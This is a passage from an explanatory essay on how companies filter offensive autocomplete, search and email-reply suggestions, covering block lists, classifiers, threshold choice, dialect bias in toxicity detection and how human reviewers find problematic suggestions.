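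In an online discussion titled *Copilot stops working on gender*, programmers complained that Copilot stopped offering completions when their code dealt with gender. One worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary categories for clothes. These complaints show that such a rule mainly hurts people whose work involves the banned subject, though individual reports can't establish how often the problem occurred.

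Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has had a similar list for urgent cases, called "Emergency Bad Words". Input's *Google blocks variations of Chinese virus from Gboard's predictive text* reported that Google added "Chinese virus", "China virus" and several variations to the list during the Covid-19 pandemic. Google also added "virus" on its own, although many people had good reason to type it then.

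Companies have an incentive to block too much. An offensive suggestion can end up in a widely shared screenshot, and Dolan-Gavitt said that nobody wants to be "the subject of the next viral thread". A missing suggestion rarely attracts attention, because users can't tell whether the company suppressed it or the system had nothing to suggest.

When a search box wrongly suppresses a suggestion, the user usually has to type only a few more characters to enter the full query and get the same results. The problem is worse on a keyboard where the user swipes a finger from letter to letter, because the keyboard has to guess the whole word. GadgetGuy's *Google says John is offensive* describes the writer's attempt to swipe a friend's name, "Dick", in Gboard. The filter blocked the name, and the keyboard entered "duck" and offered "sick", "Dickinson" and a picture of a duck.

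### Lists that become too flattering

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can leave a strange list of suggestions. Hazen and colleagues give the example of the prefix "[person] is", where the person is a polarising public figure. Before suppression, the top suggestions were "a liar", "a joke", "evil", "a moron", "wrong" and "dumb". After the insults were removed, they were "back", "right", "awesome", "king", "great" and "from where".

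This happens because searches about such people tend to be either hostile or admiring. Suppose 60% of the queries for a prefix are insults, 25% are praise and 15% are neutral. If the company removes the insults, praise makes up about 63% of what remains, and a politician whom most searchers dislike appears to be widely admired. No single suggestion is offensive, but the list misrepresents what people have searched for, and some users will conclude that the company supports the politician.

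Hazen and colleagues suggest removing praise as well, so that only neutral queries remain. In the invented example, this would leave 15% of the original queries. For Orla Quint, it would keep "married" and "running for mayor". A neutral list is easier to defend, but the company has to recognise compliments as well as insults, and it will sometimes have almost nothing to show.

### Uneven protection for different groups

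A word list protects a group only as well as it covers the words people use against that group. The best recent measurement comes from live chat rather than a suggestion feature. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the automatic moderation tool of the video streaming site Twitch. They set up private channels and sent more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text.

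AutoMod uses machine learning, but some messages disappeared before they reached it. Most of these contained particular slurs, so the researchers concluded that Twitch was using a block list at an earlier stage. To see which groups this list protected, they switched off AutoMod's filter for race, ethnicity and religion and looked at which hateful messages Twitch still caught. Of the messages caught, the early stage blocked 37.4% of those targeting Black people, compared with 8.6% of those targeting Muslims and 6.1% of those targeting Jews.

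These percentages are shares of the messages caught, so they don't mean that the list stopped more than a third of all hate against Black people. The researchers attribute the gap to the list itself, which contains the best-known racial slur in English but is much less complete for other groups. That slur appeared nearly 800 times among the messages removed early. Their explanation is plausible, but the gap might also have arisen partly because the hateful comments about Black people in the test collections used more explicit slurs. In that case, an equally thorough list for every group would still have produced unequal figures.

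The other results show how much Twitch's moderation depended on slurs. With all four discrimination filters at their strictest setting, it caught only 22% of hateful messages. About 90% of those it missed contained no swear words. Shukla and colleagues then replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive messages that Twitch had missed, and Twitch removed all of them.

The filters also blocked many messages that used sensitive words for a good purpose. When the researchers had a language model put 20 sensitive phrases into educational or supportive statements, AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twitch's guidelines permit such uses when the intention is clear.

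Twitch's results suggest that word lists block the most notorious slurs fairly well and other offensive content poorly. A stereotype such as "girls are [bad at math]" resembles the messages that AutoMod missed because it contains no word that anyone would ban. Search suggestions differ from chat messages, though, and a search company may have better lists than Twitch.

Filtering also varies by language. Google Cloud automatically removes offensive suggestions in nine languages, all European. A company with a search box in Hindi or Swahili would have to rely on its own list of up to 1,000 terms.

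### Keyboards and writing assistants in 2025 and 2026

Word lists are still a standard part of phone keyboards. FUTO Keyboard, an Android app, blocks common swear words unless the user turns the filter off, according to FUTO's *Keyboard shortcuts*. Users can also make a personal list of words they don't want to see again. HeliBoard, another Android keyboard, has a "Block offensive words" setting, which its manual lists under *Text Correction* (2025).

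A switch that turns off the filter is a sensible answer to false suppression, because adults who want to swear, or to write to someone called Dick, can decide for themselves. A personal list of blocked words is less useful against offensive suggestions. Most people will add a word only after it has appeared on their screen, and they are unlikely to notice a stereotype that builds up over many ordinary words.

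Writing assistants based on large language models have moved towards broader controls. GitHub's *Application card*, a guide to Copilot's inline suggestions that was current in July 2026, describes filters that detect harmful or offensive content but doesn't mention a list of banned words. GitHub also limits Copilot's output when it completes code, requiring it to predict the next edit within a small section of the file and produce only code, in a strict format. This resembles Smart Reply's closed set in that the model isn't supposed to answer with free-form prose, but it is looser because the model can write an edit that nobody has approved. An offensive comment or variable name could still fit the format.

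Copilot can also complete the written description of a proposed code change. To do this, the model reads the change's title, programmers' notes on their edits, and parts of the code. GitHub warns that Copilot may repeat offensive terms from this material, even though content filters check its suggestions.

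## Classifiers that detect offensive text, and their errors

Block lists stop only the wording that someone has put on them. A classifier learns from examples, so it can also score text that nobody has listed. It usually catches more offensive text than a list does, but also raises more false alarms. Companies use classifiers to screen suggestions, to clean the text that models learn from, and to train models away from offensive output, so a classifier that misjudges some group of people can affect a product in several ways at once.

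### How a classifier works

Gupta and Santos (2017), in *Learning to classify inappropriate query-completions*, built a filter for search suggestions in steps that most later systems share. To collect examples, they took queries that contained offensive terms, entered the first half of each into a commercial search engine and saved the completions, which gave them 79,174 different queries. Crowd workers judged each query about eight times on average. A query counted as inappropriate if at least a fifth of its judgements were "inappropriate", and 9.2% of the queries met that test. The definition depended on what the searcher wanted, so "what is cocaine" was acceptable but "where to buy cocaine" was not.

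The next step turns each query into numbers. The program cuts every word into overlapping three-character pieces, using # to mark where the word begins and ends, so "stupid" becomes #st, stu, tup, upi, pid and id#. The misspelling "stupiid" shares five of those six pieces, so the program can treat the two as similar even if only one appeared in the training data. A neural network converts the pieces into a vector, and training moves queries with the same label closer together and queries with different labels further apart. The program assigns a new query to the category whose centre is nearest to the query's vector. Many other classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and the company suppresses suggestions that score above a threshold it chooses.

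Recall is the share of problematic suggestions that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A common summary, called F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gupta and Santos held back 30% of their queries for testing. On these, a search engine's long-established block lists had 70.0% precision and 49.0% recall, while the neural network had 51.1% precision and 65.0% recall. The F1 scores were almost the same, at 57.6% for the lists and 57.2% for the network. But by these figures, the network caught about 350 more of the roughly 2,200 inappropriate queries in the test set than the lists did, and wrongly flagged about 900 more harmless ones.

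Some of the errors recorded for the network were made by the judges. A fifth of the judgements on the query "UN office on crime and drugs" were unfavourable, just enough for it to be labelled inappropriate, so it counted as a miss when the network accepted it.

### From decision trees to language models

Yandex, the Russian search engine, had already tested a classifier for pornographic queries in 2013. It used decision trees, which sort queries through a series of yes-or-no tests. The method added up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. The tests covered the query's words and its search results, such as how many of the top 30 pages were pornographic.

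The classifier caught 97.3% of the queries with an obvious sexual aim, at 95.2% precision, but only 22.4% of the ambiguous ones, where a word list helps least. The researchers had added some queries containing well-known pornographic words to the sample, which probably made the obvious cases even easier to catch.

Yenala, Chinnakotla and Goyal (2017) point out in *Convolutional Bi-directional LSTM for Detecting Inappropriate Query Suggestions in Web Search* that search queries are hard to classify because they are short, ambiguous and often misspelled. Their neural network combines neighbouring words, then processes the query forwards and backwards. On 4,000 test queries, 178 of them inappropriate, it had 92.5% precision and 82.5% recall. Decision trees had 79.3% precision and 27.8% recall, and a filter made of keywords and patterns had 62.5% precision and 21.4% recall.

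The network caught "hore in the bible" despite the misspelling. It also correctly allowed a search for Marvin Gaye's song "If I Should Die Tonight", which the pattern filter had flagged. But it missed a racist query about Asians that the pattern filter caught because the slur was on its keyword list, which is a good reason to run both filters.

These results look far better than those of Gupta and Santos, but the two tests used different standards. Yenala and colleagues counted a query as inappropriate only if most of the nine judges did, so many borderline queries were counted as clean. The test also included only 178 inappropriate queries, so the recall figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

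Labelling queries by hand is slow, and examples that people think up will leave out most slang. *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest* (Mahabal, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that finds more examples by relying on people's tendency to stay on one subject for several searches in a row. If at least three other queries in a short session are about drugs, that is weak evidence that the remaining query is too, and the evidence is stronger if this happens in many sessions. The program expanded 20 queries about drugs into 15,670, more than 99% of them correct.

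The method can detect "wake and bake", which refers to marijuana though each word is harmless. It can also recognize "instant pot meal" as innocent, because people search for it alongside recipes. Queries with middling scores, such as "high on life", are left out, and the rest are used to train an ordinary text classifier. The classifier still gets some of these examples wrong, such as "durban poison", a strain of marijuana, so Pinterest can store the correct labels and use them to override it. Unsafe suggestions on the site fell by 90%, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmless suggestions were also removed.

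Classifiers now also help to train the models that write suggestions. In Apple's app search, a safety classifier trained on human labels checks every query in a list, and a single unsafe query makes the whole list unsafe. Yuan and colleagues use the verdicts to filter training data and to calculate a reward for each list that the model writes:

reward = format × (w₁ × relevance + w₂ × engagement + w₃ × safety + …)

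The remaining terms measure variety and whether the suggestions match real apps. Format is 1 if the list has the right layout and 0 otherwise, so a badly laid-out list gets no reward. Safety is only one term in the sum, so depending on the weights, a list with an unsafe suggestion could still get a fairly good reward if people seemed likely to click on it. This may be one reason some unsafe suggestions remained after training.

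This kind of training can also teach a model to make helpful suggestions. After "i feel deep depression", Apple's model offers crisis hotlines and other sources of support, whereas a filter could only remove harmful suggestions, perhaps leaving none.

Some mistakes are hard to avoid because the query lacks the necessary information. Hazen and colleagues give the example of "serial killer" followed by a name. This is defamatory about most people but a reasonable search about a convicted murderer, so the program has to look the person up. They also found insults in Bing's logs that people had spelled by ear, such as "eediot". Adding a full stop, as in "st.upid", could be enough to make an early version of Perspective API, the toxicity classifier, misjudge an insult.

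### Filtering between keystrokes

A filter for suggestions has to run within tight time limits, such as Smart Compose's 60 milliseconds. It may also have to check many suggestions, because someone who types a 20-letter query may send 20 requests. If the system considers ten candidates for each request, the filter has to make 200 checks for one search. A search engine that suggests past queries can score them in advance and store the results, so it can use a slower, more thorough classifier. Text that a model generates as the user types has to be checked immediately.

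Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, built its filter into the model that generates query suggestions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation*, explain that running a separate classifier afterwards would add delay. During training, a classifier ranks the generator's candidates and inserts a "reject" marker where the scores fall below a threshold. The generator learns to make acceptable queries more probable than the marker and unacceptable ones less probable.

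The system discards every candidate that ranks below the marker. For instance, if the marker's probability is 0.05, the system shows a candidate at 0.20 but discards one at 0.02. If every candidate ranks below the marker, the user sees no suggestions, as intended when the prefix is an obscenity. By 2025 the system was handling most searches on an app with hundreds of millions of users.

Kuaishou's filter rejects misspelled and politically sensitive queries as well as abusive ones, so Wang and colleagues use "detoxification" in an unusually broad sense. Changing the threshold would presumably mean retraining the generator, whereas a company with a separate filter can change its threshold immediately.

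Chatbots need fast filters too, because they display text while they are still generating it. Many of the filters that developers published in 2025 and 2026 check each token, meaning a word or part of a word, as the model produces it. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels every token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. Such a filter can run alongside the model as long as it keeps up, which *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses as a ratio:

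ρ = time per verdict / model's average time per token

The ratio ρ is the time the filter takes divided by the time the model takes. If ρ is below 1, the filter finishes in time to stop the next token from reaching the user. For example, if the filter takes 5 milliseconds and the model takes 20, ρ is 0.25. *Kelp* (2025) describes a small filter that adds less than half a millisecond per token, or under 5 milliseconds for a ten-token suggestion.

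In November, *PGuard* (2026) introduced another Alibaba filter, which saves time by reusing the language model's calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. PGuard combines the activations from several layers and converts them into a probability for each of 29 kinds of risk. On a model with 122 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this increased the running time by 0.82% to 2.26%.

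PGuard, using a smaller model, had an average F1 score of 0.836 on written requests. Yenala and colleagues' network scored 0.872 nine years earlier, but on a narrower task. PGuard's tests also included attempts to trick a chatbot and requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, so comparing the two scores isn't enough to tell whether filters have improved.

Checking every token can make a filter less accurate. *SentGuard* (2026) attributes unstable verdicts and frequent false positives to how little meaning a fragment carries, and its own filter waits for complete sentences. An email that begins "I could kill" may well continue "for a coffee". Most suggestions are a few words long, so a program can finish one and score it as a whole before displaying it. Gemini's drafts in Gmail are longer, but they don't have to appear between two keystrokes, so they can also be checked before they are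 shown.

### When problems are rare

If problematic suggestions are rare, most of the suggestions that even an accurate filter flags will be harmless. Suppose 1,000 of every 1,000,000 suggestions are problematic, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 950 problematic suggestions and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the flagged suggestions will be harmless.

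| | Suppressed | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The filter's precision is only about 9%, meaning that it suppresses more than ten harmless suggestions for every problematic one. It is still effective, reducing the rate of problematic suggestions from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000.

Precision depends heavily on how common problematic suggestions are. Gupta and Santos estimate that 5% to 10% of logged queries are unsuitable as suggestions. At 5%, the same filter would stop 47,500 problematic suggestions and 9,500 harmless ones, so five in six of the suggestions it stopped would be problematic.

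Precision measured in a laboratory can be misleading when problematic queries are more common in the test data than in real use. Gupta and Santos started from offensive prefixes, so problematic queries were common in their collection. Their network's 51.1% precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 6.3% of harmless queries. If only 1,000 of a million suggestions were problematic, the network would block 650 of them along with about 63,000 harmless ones, for a precision of roughly 1%.

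A second check can recover some of the harmless suggestions that a filter has flagged. *PGuard* describes using a fast filter to check everything and a slower, more careful model to review only what the fast one flags. In the table above, the slower model would have to review 1.1% of all suggestions. This would suit logged queries, where there is time for a second check, better than text that has to appear before the next keystroke.

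### Choosing the threshold

A company that lowers its classifier's threshold blocks more problematic suggestions, but also more harmless ones. How low the threshold should be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a suggestion is problematic, H the harm of showing a problematic suggestion, and B the harm of blocking a harmless one.

Showing the suggestion has an expected cost of p × H, because it does harm only if it is problematic. Suppressing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, because the user loses something only if it was harmless. Suppression is the better choice when:

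p × H > (1 − p) × B

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + H) > B, so the company should suppress the suggestion when:

p > B / (B + H)

If showing a problematic suggestion is as bad as suppressing a harmless one, the company should suppress any suggestion that is more than 50% likely to be problematic. If showing a problematic suggestion is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and the company should suppress even a suggestion that is 98% likely to be harmless.

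The same reasoning applies to comparing whole filters. Gupta and Santos's network makes 350 more catches than the block lists but raises 900 more false alarms, so it is better if H is at least 2.6 times B. The filter in the table is better than no filter if H is at least 10.5 times B.

Most companies would probably accept both ratios. B is small because a search user who loses a harmless suggestion only has to type a little more, whereas a social network that wrongly deletes a post removes something its author chose to say. H, however, may include an insult that thousands of people see, or a lawsuit. Gupta and Santos say that search engines deliberately prefer false alarms to misses, for legal and geopolitical reasons.

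The rule works only if the classifier's score is a true probability, meaning that about 20 of every 100 texts with a score of 0.2 are problematic. Many classifiers' scores are not true probabilities, so engineers have to calibrate them by adjusting them against labelled examples. A false accusation against a named person does more harm than a mild swear word, so a company may want a separate threshold for each category, as PGuard allows. B is also higher on a swipe keyboard than in a search box.

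A more serious limitation is that the rule adds up the harm from errors across all users and ignores how it is distributed. If 2% of harmless suggestions concern some minority, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless suggestions overall might flag a quarter of the ones about that minority and about 0.5% of the rest. The total harm would be the same as if the errors were spread evenly, but the minority would get a much worse service.

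### Cleaning the data and steering the model

Companies can also remove offensive text before training a model. When Google built C4, a large collection of web pages since used to train many language models, it dropped every page that contained a word on a list of offensive words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated that this filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The filter was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including some that were neither offensive nor sexual.

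A program guessed the dialect of each page from its words. If it treated swearing as a sign of African American English, the true gap between dialects in how often pages were removed would be smaller than the measured one. But a rule that drops a whole page for one word is bound to remove a lot of ordinary writing, and a model that has seen little text in a dialect will be worse at completing sentences in it.

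Another approach, which researchers call detoxification, changes the model's behaviour. Brown, Wingate and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces*, trained a small network that reads the activations of GPT-2 as it runs and adds corrections to them, without permanently changing GPT-2 itself. The small network's training minimised a sum of three penalties:

total penalty = α × content + γ × fluency + β × stability

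For offensive speech, the content penalty is high when a classifier detects it in the corrected activations. The fluency penalty is high when a second classifier can distinguish the corrected activations from natural ones, and the stability penalty grows with the size of the correction. When Brown and colleagues used these corrections to make GPT-2 write about cats, the target appeared in 47.6% of outputs, compared with none from the unmodified model.

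In this method a classifier still determines what counts as offensive, so its errors can carry over into the text the model writes. Two studies in 2021 measured how several kinds of detoxification affect models' handling of different groups' English. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. Detoxification raised perplexity much more for African American English than for White-aligned English.

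Welbl and colleagues, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found that detoxification greatly reduced automatic toxicity scores but also made the models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier when it still scored an output as highly toxic. Many of these outputs were false positives, as one would expect once toxic outputs had become rare.

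If detoxification lowers a model's probabilities for African American English, fewer completions in that dialect will clear a confidence threshold like Smart Compose's. People who write in it will see fewer suggestions, which would be easy to overlook because nothing on the screen will look wrong.

There is also some evidence that removing all toxic text from a model's training data can make its toxicity harder to correct. Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of a small language model, Olmo-1B, with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Adding more of this text made the model more toxic before correction. But it also made toxicity easier to isolate in the model's activations, so corrections of the kind Brown and colleagues used could remove it more precisely. With a moderate amount of 4chan text, the corrected model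 had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability than one trained on clean text alone.

This is a reason to doubt that the cleanest data always produce the safest product, but only if the company corrects the activations whenever the model runs. Without that correction, the extra toxic text made the results worse. A phone keyboard's model is also far smaller than Olmo-1B and may not represent toxicity distinctly enough for the method to work.

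### Dialect and biased labels

Classifiers misjudge dialect partly because of how people label the training examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a study by Sap and colleagues (2019), which found that text with features of African American English was more likely to be labeled toxic in widely used collections of hate speech. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that at least part of the bias came from how people read the tweets, so collecting more labels in the same way would reproduce it.

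Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

Words for groups of people can mislead a classifier in a similar way. If most training sentences that contain "gay" are abusive, the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse, and may flag "my gay uncle is visiting". Engineers can test for this with artificial sentences that are identical except for the group they name.

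The low thresholds that suit suggestion features can make a modest bias much worse. Suppose annotators wrongly label 5% of harmless tweets in Standard American English as offensive, and 10% of those in African American English. A classifier that matches these labels gives typical harmless tweets scores of 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. With a threshold of 0.5, both pass. With a threshold of 0.08, which the cost rule could easily produce, the filter suppresses only the typical tweet in African American English. The rule works only if p is correct, and here p is too high for one dialect.

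Newer tests suggest that the bias has persisted. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, and found that its average score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English. For the category of "identity hate", it was 8.8 times as high. A few extreme scores can raise an average, so we can't infer from these ratios how many harmless texts would exceed a given threshold. Ghimire also built a teaching tool that lets users move the threshold, and argues that the more worrying harm comes from the seemingly neutral threshold that people choose.

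Reward models, which grade answers during post-training, have a related problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American English than for texts in what they call White Mainstream English. The models often gave the African American English texts lower grades, and they steered conversations towards White Mainstream English even when the user wrote in African American English. Gmail's suggested replies are meant to match the user's style, and a model trained with such a reward model might do this less well for some users than for others.

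Neither test covers newer filters, such as PGuard. Some of the bias may be fairly easy to prevent in new data, since Sap and colleagues changed annotators' judgements just by telling them the likely dialect of the text. To correct an existing classifier, a company would have to relabel the old examples in the same way and retrain it.

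## How reviewers find and judge problematic suggestions

Someone has to find a problematic suggestion before anyone can put it on a block list or use it to train a classifier. Hazen and colleagues call this step "surprisingly under-explored". They describe the usual methods as an ad hoc mixture of designers' intuition and some automated searching.

Finding bad queries is hard mainly because most queries are rare. Golebiewski and boyd point out that far more people search for basketball than for underwater basket weaving. A reviewer who works down from the most common queries will therefore check basketball early and may never reach underwater basket weaving. Reading suggestions at random doesn't help much either. If a search engine shows a billion suggestions a day and one in a million of them is a new insult, the insult appears about 1,000 times a day, but reviewers who read 100,000 random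 suggestions have about a 90% chance of missing it.

Reviewers can't list every insult in advance, because people keep inventing new ones. Some users have agreed to use harmless words for the groups they want to attack, in order to get past hate-speech filters.

### Where reviewers look

Users report some problematic suggestions. Google has a form for this, and in 2020 Bing had a "Feedback" link at the bottom of the page. Search engines usually remove a reported suggestion quickly, but by then at least one person has seen it. Reports also tend to concern insults that many people would recognise. In 2016 the press covered "are jews evil" and a similar suggestion about women, and a Google representative said suggestions "may be unexpected or unpleasant", according to Refinery29 (2016). An insult that only a small community understands is unlikely to get that much attention.

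For *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular users of search engines, who all agreed that the reporting tools were hard to find. They valued these tools but wanted to know what happened to their reports and why. They also wanted to see the sources behind each suggestion and to have their own blocking and muting tools. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common these views are. But if regular users struggle to find the reporting link, the number of reports about a suggestion is a poor measure of how many people it bothered.

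Search companies may employ red teams, people assigned to find a system's failures before users do. A red team can discover whole types of problem that the developers hadn't thought of, but its members look for things they know about, in languages they speak. Rutgers' *Online Autocompletes Are More Likely to Yield COVID-19 Misinformation in Spanish* describes research in which suggestions about COVID-19 were more likely to lead to misleading results for people who typed in Spanish than in English, a difference that a team working only in English could not have noticed.

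A company can estimate how much its red teams miss by having two of them work separately. Say the first finds 60 problematic suggestions and the second finds 50, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. The first team therefore found 40% of what the second team found. If it also found 40% of all problematic suggestions, there are 60 / 0.4 = 150, of which the two teams together have found 90. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the same obvious cases.

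Once reviewers have some examples, software can help them find more. They can collect all queries that fit a template, such as "[person] is …", and read the most frequent endings across all names. An insult that people searched for three times about each of 500 politicians is rare in any one politician's list, but it appears 1,500 times under the template. Researchers have used similar patterns, such as "I really hate …", to find out which groups people attack. Templates miss insults that are phrased unusually.

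Search engines also record which pages people click after each query. A program can use these records to give each query a vector, so that queries that lead people to the same pages have similar vectors even if they share no words. Reviewers then read the queries closest to a known bad one. This works well for finding new wordings of old insults, but it probably won't reveal an unfamiliar kind of problem because the search starts from known examples.

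In active learning, a classifier scores a large number of unlabelled queries, and people label the ones with the least certain scores. Developers retrain the classifier on the new labels and repeat the process. This saves effort because a label for a borderline query usually improves the classifier more than a label for an obvious one. However, this method can miss queries that the classifier scores confidently but wrongly. "Women have [babies for welfare]" contains no offensive word, so a classifier might give it a score of 0.01, and reviewers would never see it.

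Reviewers can also check the pages that a query leads to. A harmless-looking query may lead to malware, pornography or calls for violence, and Hazen and colleagues argue that a search engine should never suggest such a query. Checking pages works less well for stereotypes. A search for "girls are bad at math" may well return ten respectable articles explaining why the claim is false, but the suggestion still shows the claim to everyone who types "girls are".

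### From complaint to retraining

For example, no list or template caught the suggestion "orla quint is only in it for the money", an accusation against an invented politician. A user reports it, and a moderator agrees that it is unproven and damaging. The moderator blocks the exact query, then searches the query log for close variants, such as "is orla quint only in it for the money", and blocks those too.

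The developers then write a template to block the same accusation against other politicians, but they have to test it first. A loose rule that blocked any name followed by "only in it for the money" would also block searches for *We're Only in It for the Money*, a 1968 album by Frank Zappa's band, the Mothers of Invention.

Next, reviewers look at queries with similar click patterns. They might find "orla quint greedy", which is another insult, and "orla quint salary", which is a fair question about a public official. They label both and add them to the classifier's training data. After retraining, the classifier may recognise accusations of greed that use words nobody has listed.

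A company that stops after the first step has to wait for a new complaint about every politician, which may be one reason problems have lasted so long. Kayser-Bril (2020) reported in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* that search engines were still suggesting slanderous and false statements after a decade of legal action.

### Judging a suggestion with its prefix

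Reviewers who see only the finished query can miss suggestions that are problematic only after certain prefixes. Most would probably approve "what does the bible say about abortion", but Hazen and colleagues think it may be problematic when the user has typed only "what does the", because the user has not mentioned a controversial subject.

Olteanu and colleagues ran experiments that separated suggestions that are problematic only after certain prefixes from those that are problematic after any prefix. They worked from real query logs and compared crowd workers' objections with a list of known types of problem. They covered common searches as well as topics that few or no people search for. Suggestions whose offensiveness depended on the prefix were common enough that the researchers warned that ordinary labelling may miss some types of problem entirely.

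Fixing this would take a lot of work. The Bible query has 38 characters, so it could appear after any of 37 shorter prefixes. Judging it only at the end of each word would leave six prefixes, and a company could start with the ones people type most often.

The experiments also suggest that reviewers should look beyond insults to people. Earlier research had concentrated on individuals and social groups, but Hazen and colleagues, three of whom also ran these experiments, cite them as evidence that the targets are often much more varied. Their examples include "should i kill [my cat]", "cancer is [not real]" and "religion is [stupid]", none of which a red team would find if it tested only names and nationalities.

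The user's intention can make a suggestion harder to judge. Someone who believes garlic cures cancer may want the suggestion "garlic [cures cancer]", so it is both useful and harmful. Hazen and colleagues leave open whether a search engine should show it. Suppressing it seems better, because the believer can still type the full query, and other people who type "garlic" won't see a false medical claim they never asked about.

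### Suggested replies that don't fit

A suggested reply can be polite and still be wrong for the message it answers. In *I Can't Reply with That* (2021), Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues began studying this problem by interviewing 15 employees of a large North American technology company. The employees found suggested replies useful for simple confirmations but generally too curt for refusals. One estimated that about half of the suggestions seemed impolite. Another had seen "he could not make it", which sounded as if someone had died. Some had assumed that clicking a suggestion would send it immediately, but it normally only creates a draft.

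The researchers then wrote 132 pairs of emails and replies, covering seven kinds of problem. About 84% of the replies came from suggestions that a large email provider was using in April 2019, some with small changes.

| Kind of problem | Email | Suggested reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonant | A doctor has found the sender in good health | "That's too bad." |
| Confusing | The sender is passing on some documents | "You are very special." |
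| Impolite | The sender asks if the recipient will be around | "No." |
| Unprofessional | The sender asks for another copy of an email | "Yup." |
| Over-positive | The sender promises to send attachments later | "You are fantastic!" |
| Cultural | The sender suggests getting a coffee | "I am down for that." |
| Gender-assuming | The sender feels ill and is going to the doctor | "Let me know what he says." |

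Each of the 132 pairs of emails and replies appeared in 12 versions, which varied who sent the email (a friend, sibling, parent, coworker, supervisor or mentor) and whether it had a greeting and closing. Six people judged each version, giving 9,504 ratings from 259 North American crowd workers. They rated how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient the reply was, and said whether they would send it unchanged. They could also rewrite it and explain why.

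Judges considered the dissonant replies the least appropriate, even worse than the impolite ones. The sender's identity made a smaller difference. Judges would have sent 35.6% of replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent. The greeting and closing hardly mattered.

The judges rewrote the reply in 70% of cases, and were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. They added an average of 6.9 words to the impolite replies, often including "sorry". Google's first suggested replies always included a refusal when the other options all meant yes, but a bare "no" gives users little choice if they feel they can't send it.

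Over-positive, cultural and gender-assuming replies got fairly good ratings, so a company that looked only at the averages would probably have approved them. But judges raised concerns about assumed gender in more than 80 written comments, with one asking how the writer knew that someone was a "she". Explanations were optional, and judges gave them for only 28% of their changes, so others may have had the same objection.

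Over-positive replies are especially easy to miss. Only one of the 15 employees mentioned that the suggestions seemed very positive, and did not mind. In the experiment, though, judges tended to tone these replies down. Robertson and colleagues warn that an eager suggestion such as "Yes, absolutely" could push someone into agreeing to work at the weekend, and an email provider that measures success by clicks would count it as a good suggestion.

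The researchers chose these pairs because they expected problems, so the results can't show how often such replies appear in real mailboxes. The judges also didn't risk offending a real supervisor. But the experiment shows that reviewers can recognize several kinds of bad reply only if they see the original email, and that asking them for a better reply can reveal problems that don't show up in a rating.

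### Why judges disagree

Careful readers often disagree about how to classify a problem, even with clear instructions. Before their experiment, Robertson and colleagues had a professional editor sort the pairs into the seven categories, and the editor agreed with them on 80%. They then revised the pairs and made the definitions more uniform, but a second editor agreed on only 71%. Without the cultural and over-positive categories, agreement was 82%. Some cultural phrases seemed good to one reader and baffling to another. For example, a North American judge wrote that "She'll be right!", an Australian phrase meaning that everything will be fine, "made no sense".

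People also disagree about what a good system should do. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) sent messages to three reply systems, changing details such as the names, countries, dialect or spelling, and then asked crowd workers what replies they expected. Some people wanted the system to adapt, for example because cultures and social norms differ. Others wanted it to treat everyone alike, partly because adapting requires guesses about people that may be wrong. Better instructions can't settle this disagreement, since both sides understand the question, so the company has to choose and should probably explain its choice.

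In the same tests, some messages got no suggestions at all, including messages with the name "Adolph" and those that spelled "freezing" as "freeeezing". For the vast majority of the 226 country names, messages that mentioned the country also got none. Lucy and colleagues point out that missing suggestions can imply that some groups need the service less than others. Reviewers would miss these gaps if they read only the suggestions on the screen, so they have to send the same message with different names and check which versions get no suggestions.

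Reviewers' politics can also affect their judgements. Someone who dislikes a politician may consider "[person] is corrupt" fair comment when a supporter would consider it slander. Hazen and colleagues want companies to remove or account for such biases when designing labelling tasks. Replacing the name with a placeholder is one way to do that, and it should make judgements more consistent. But a reviewer who can't see the name can't check whether the accusation is true, so someone else has to.

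### Accusations, history and news

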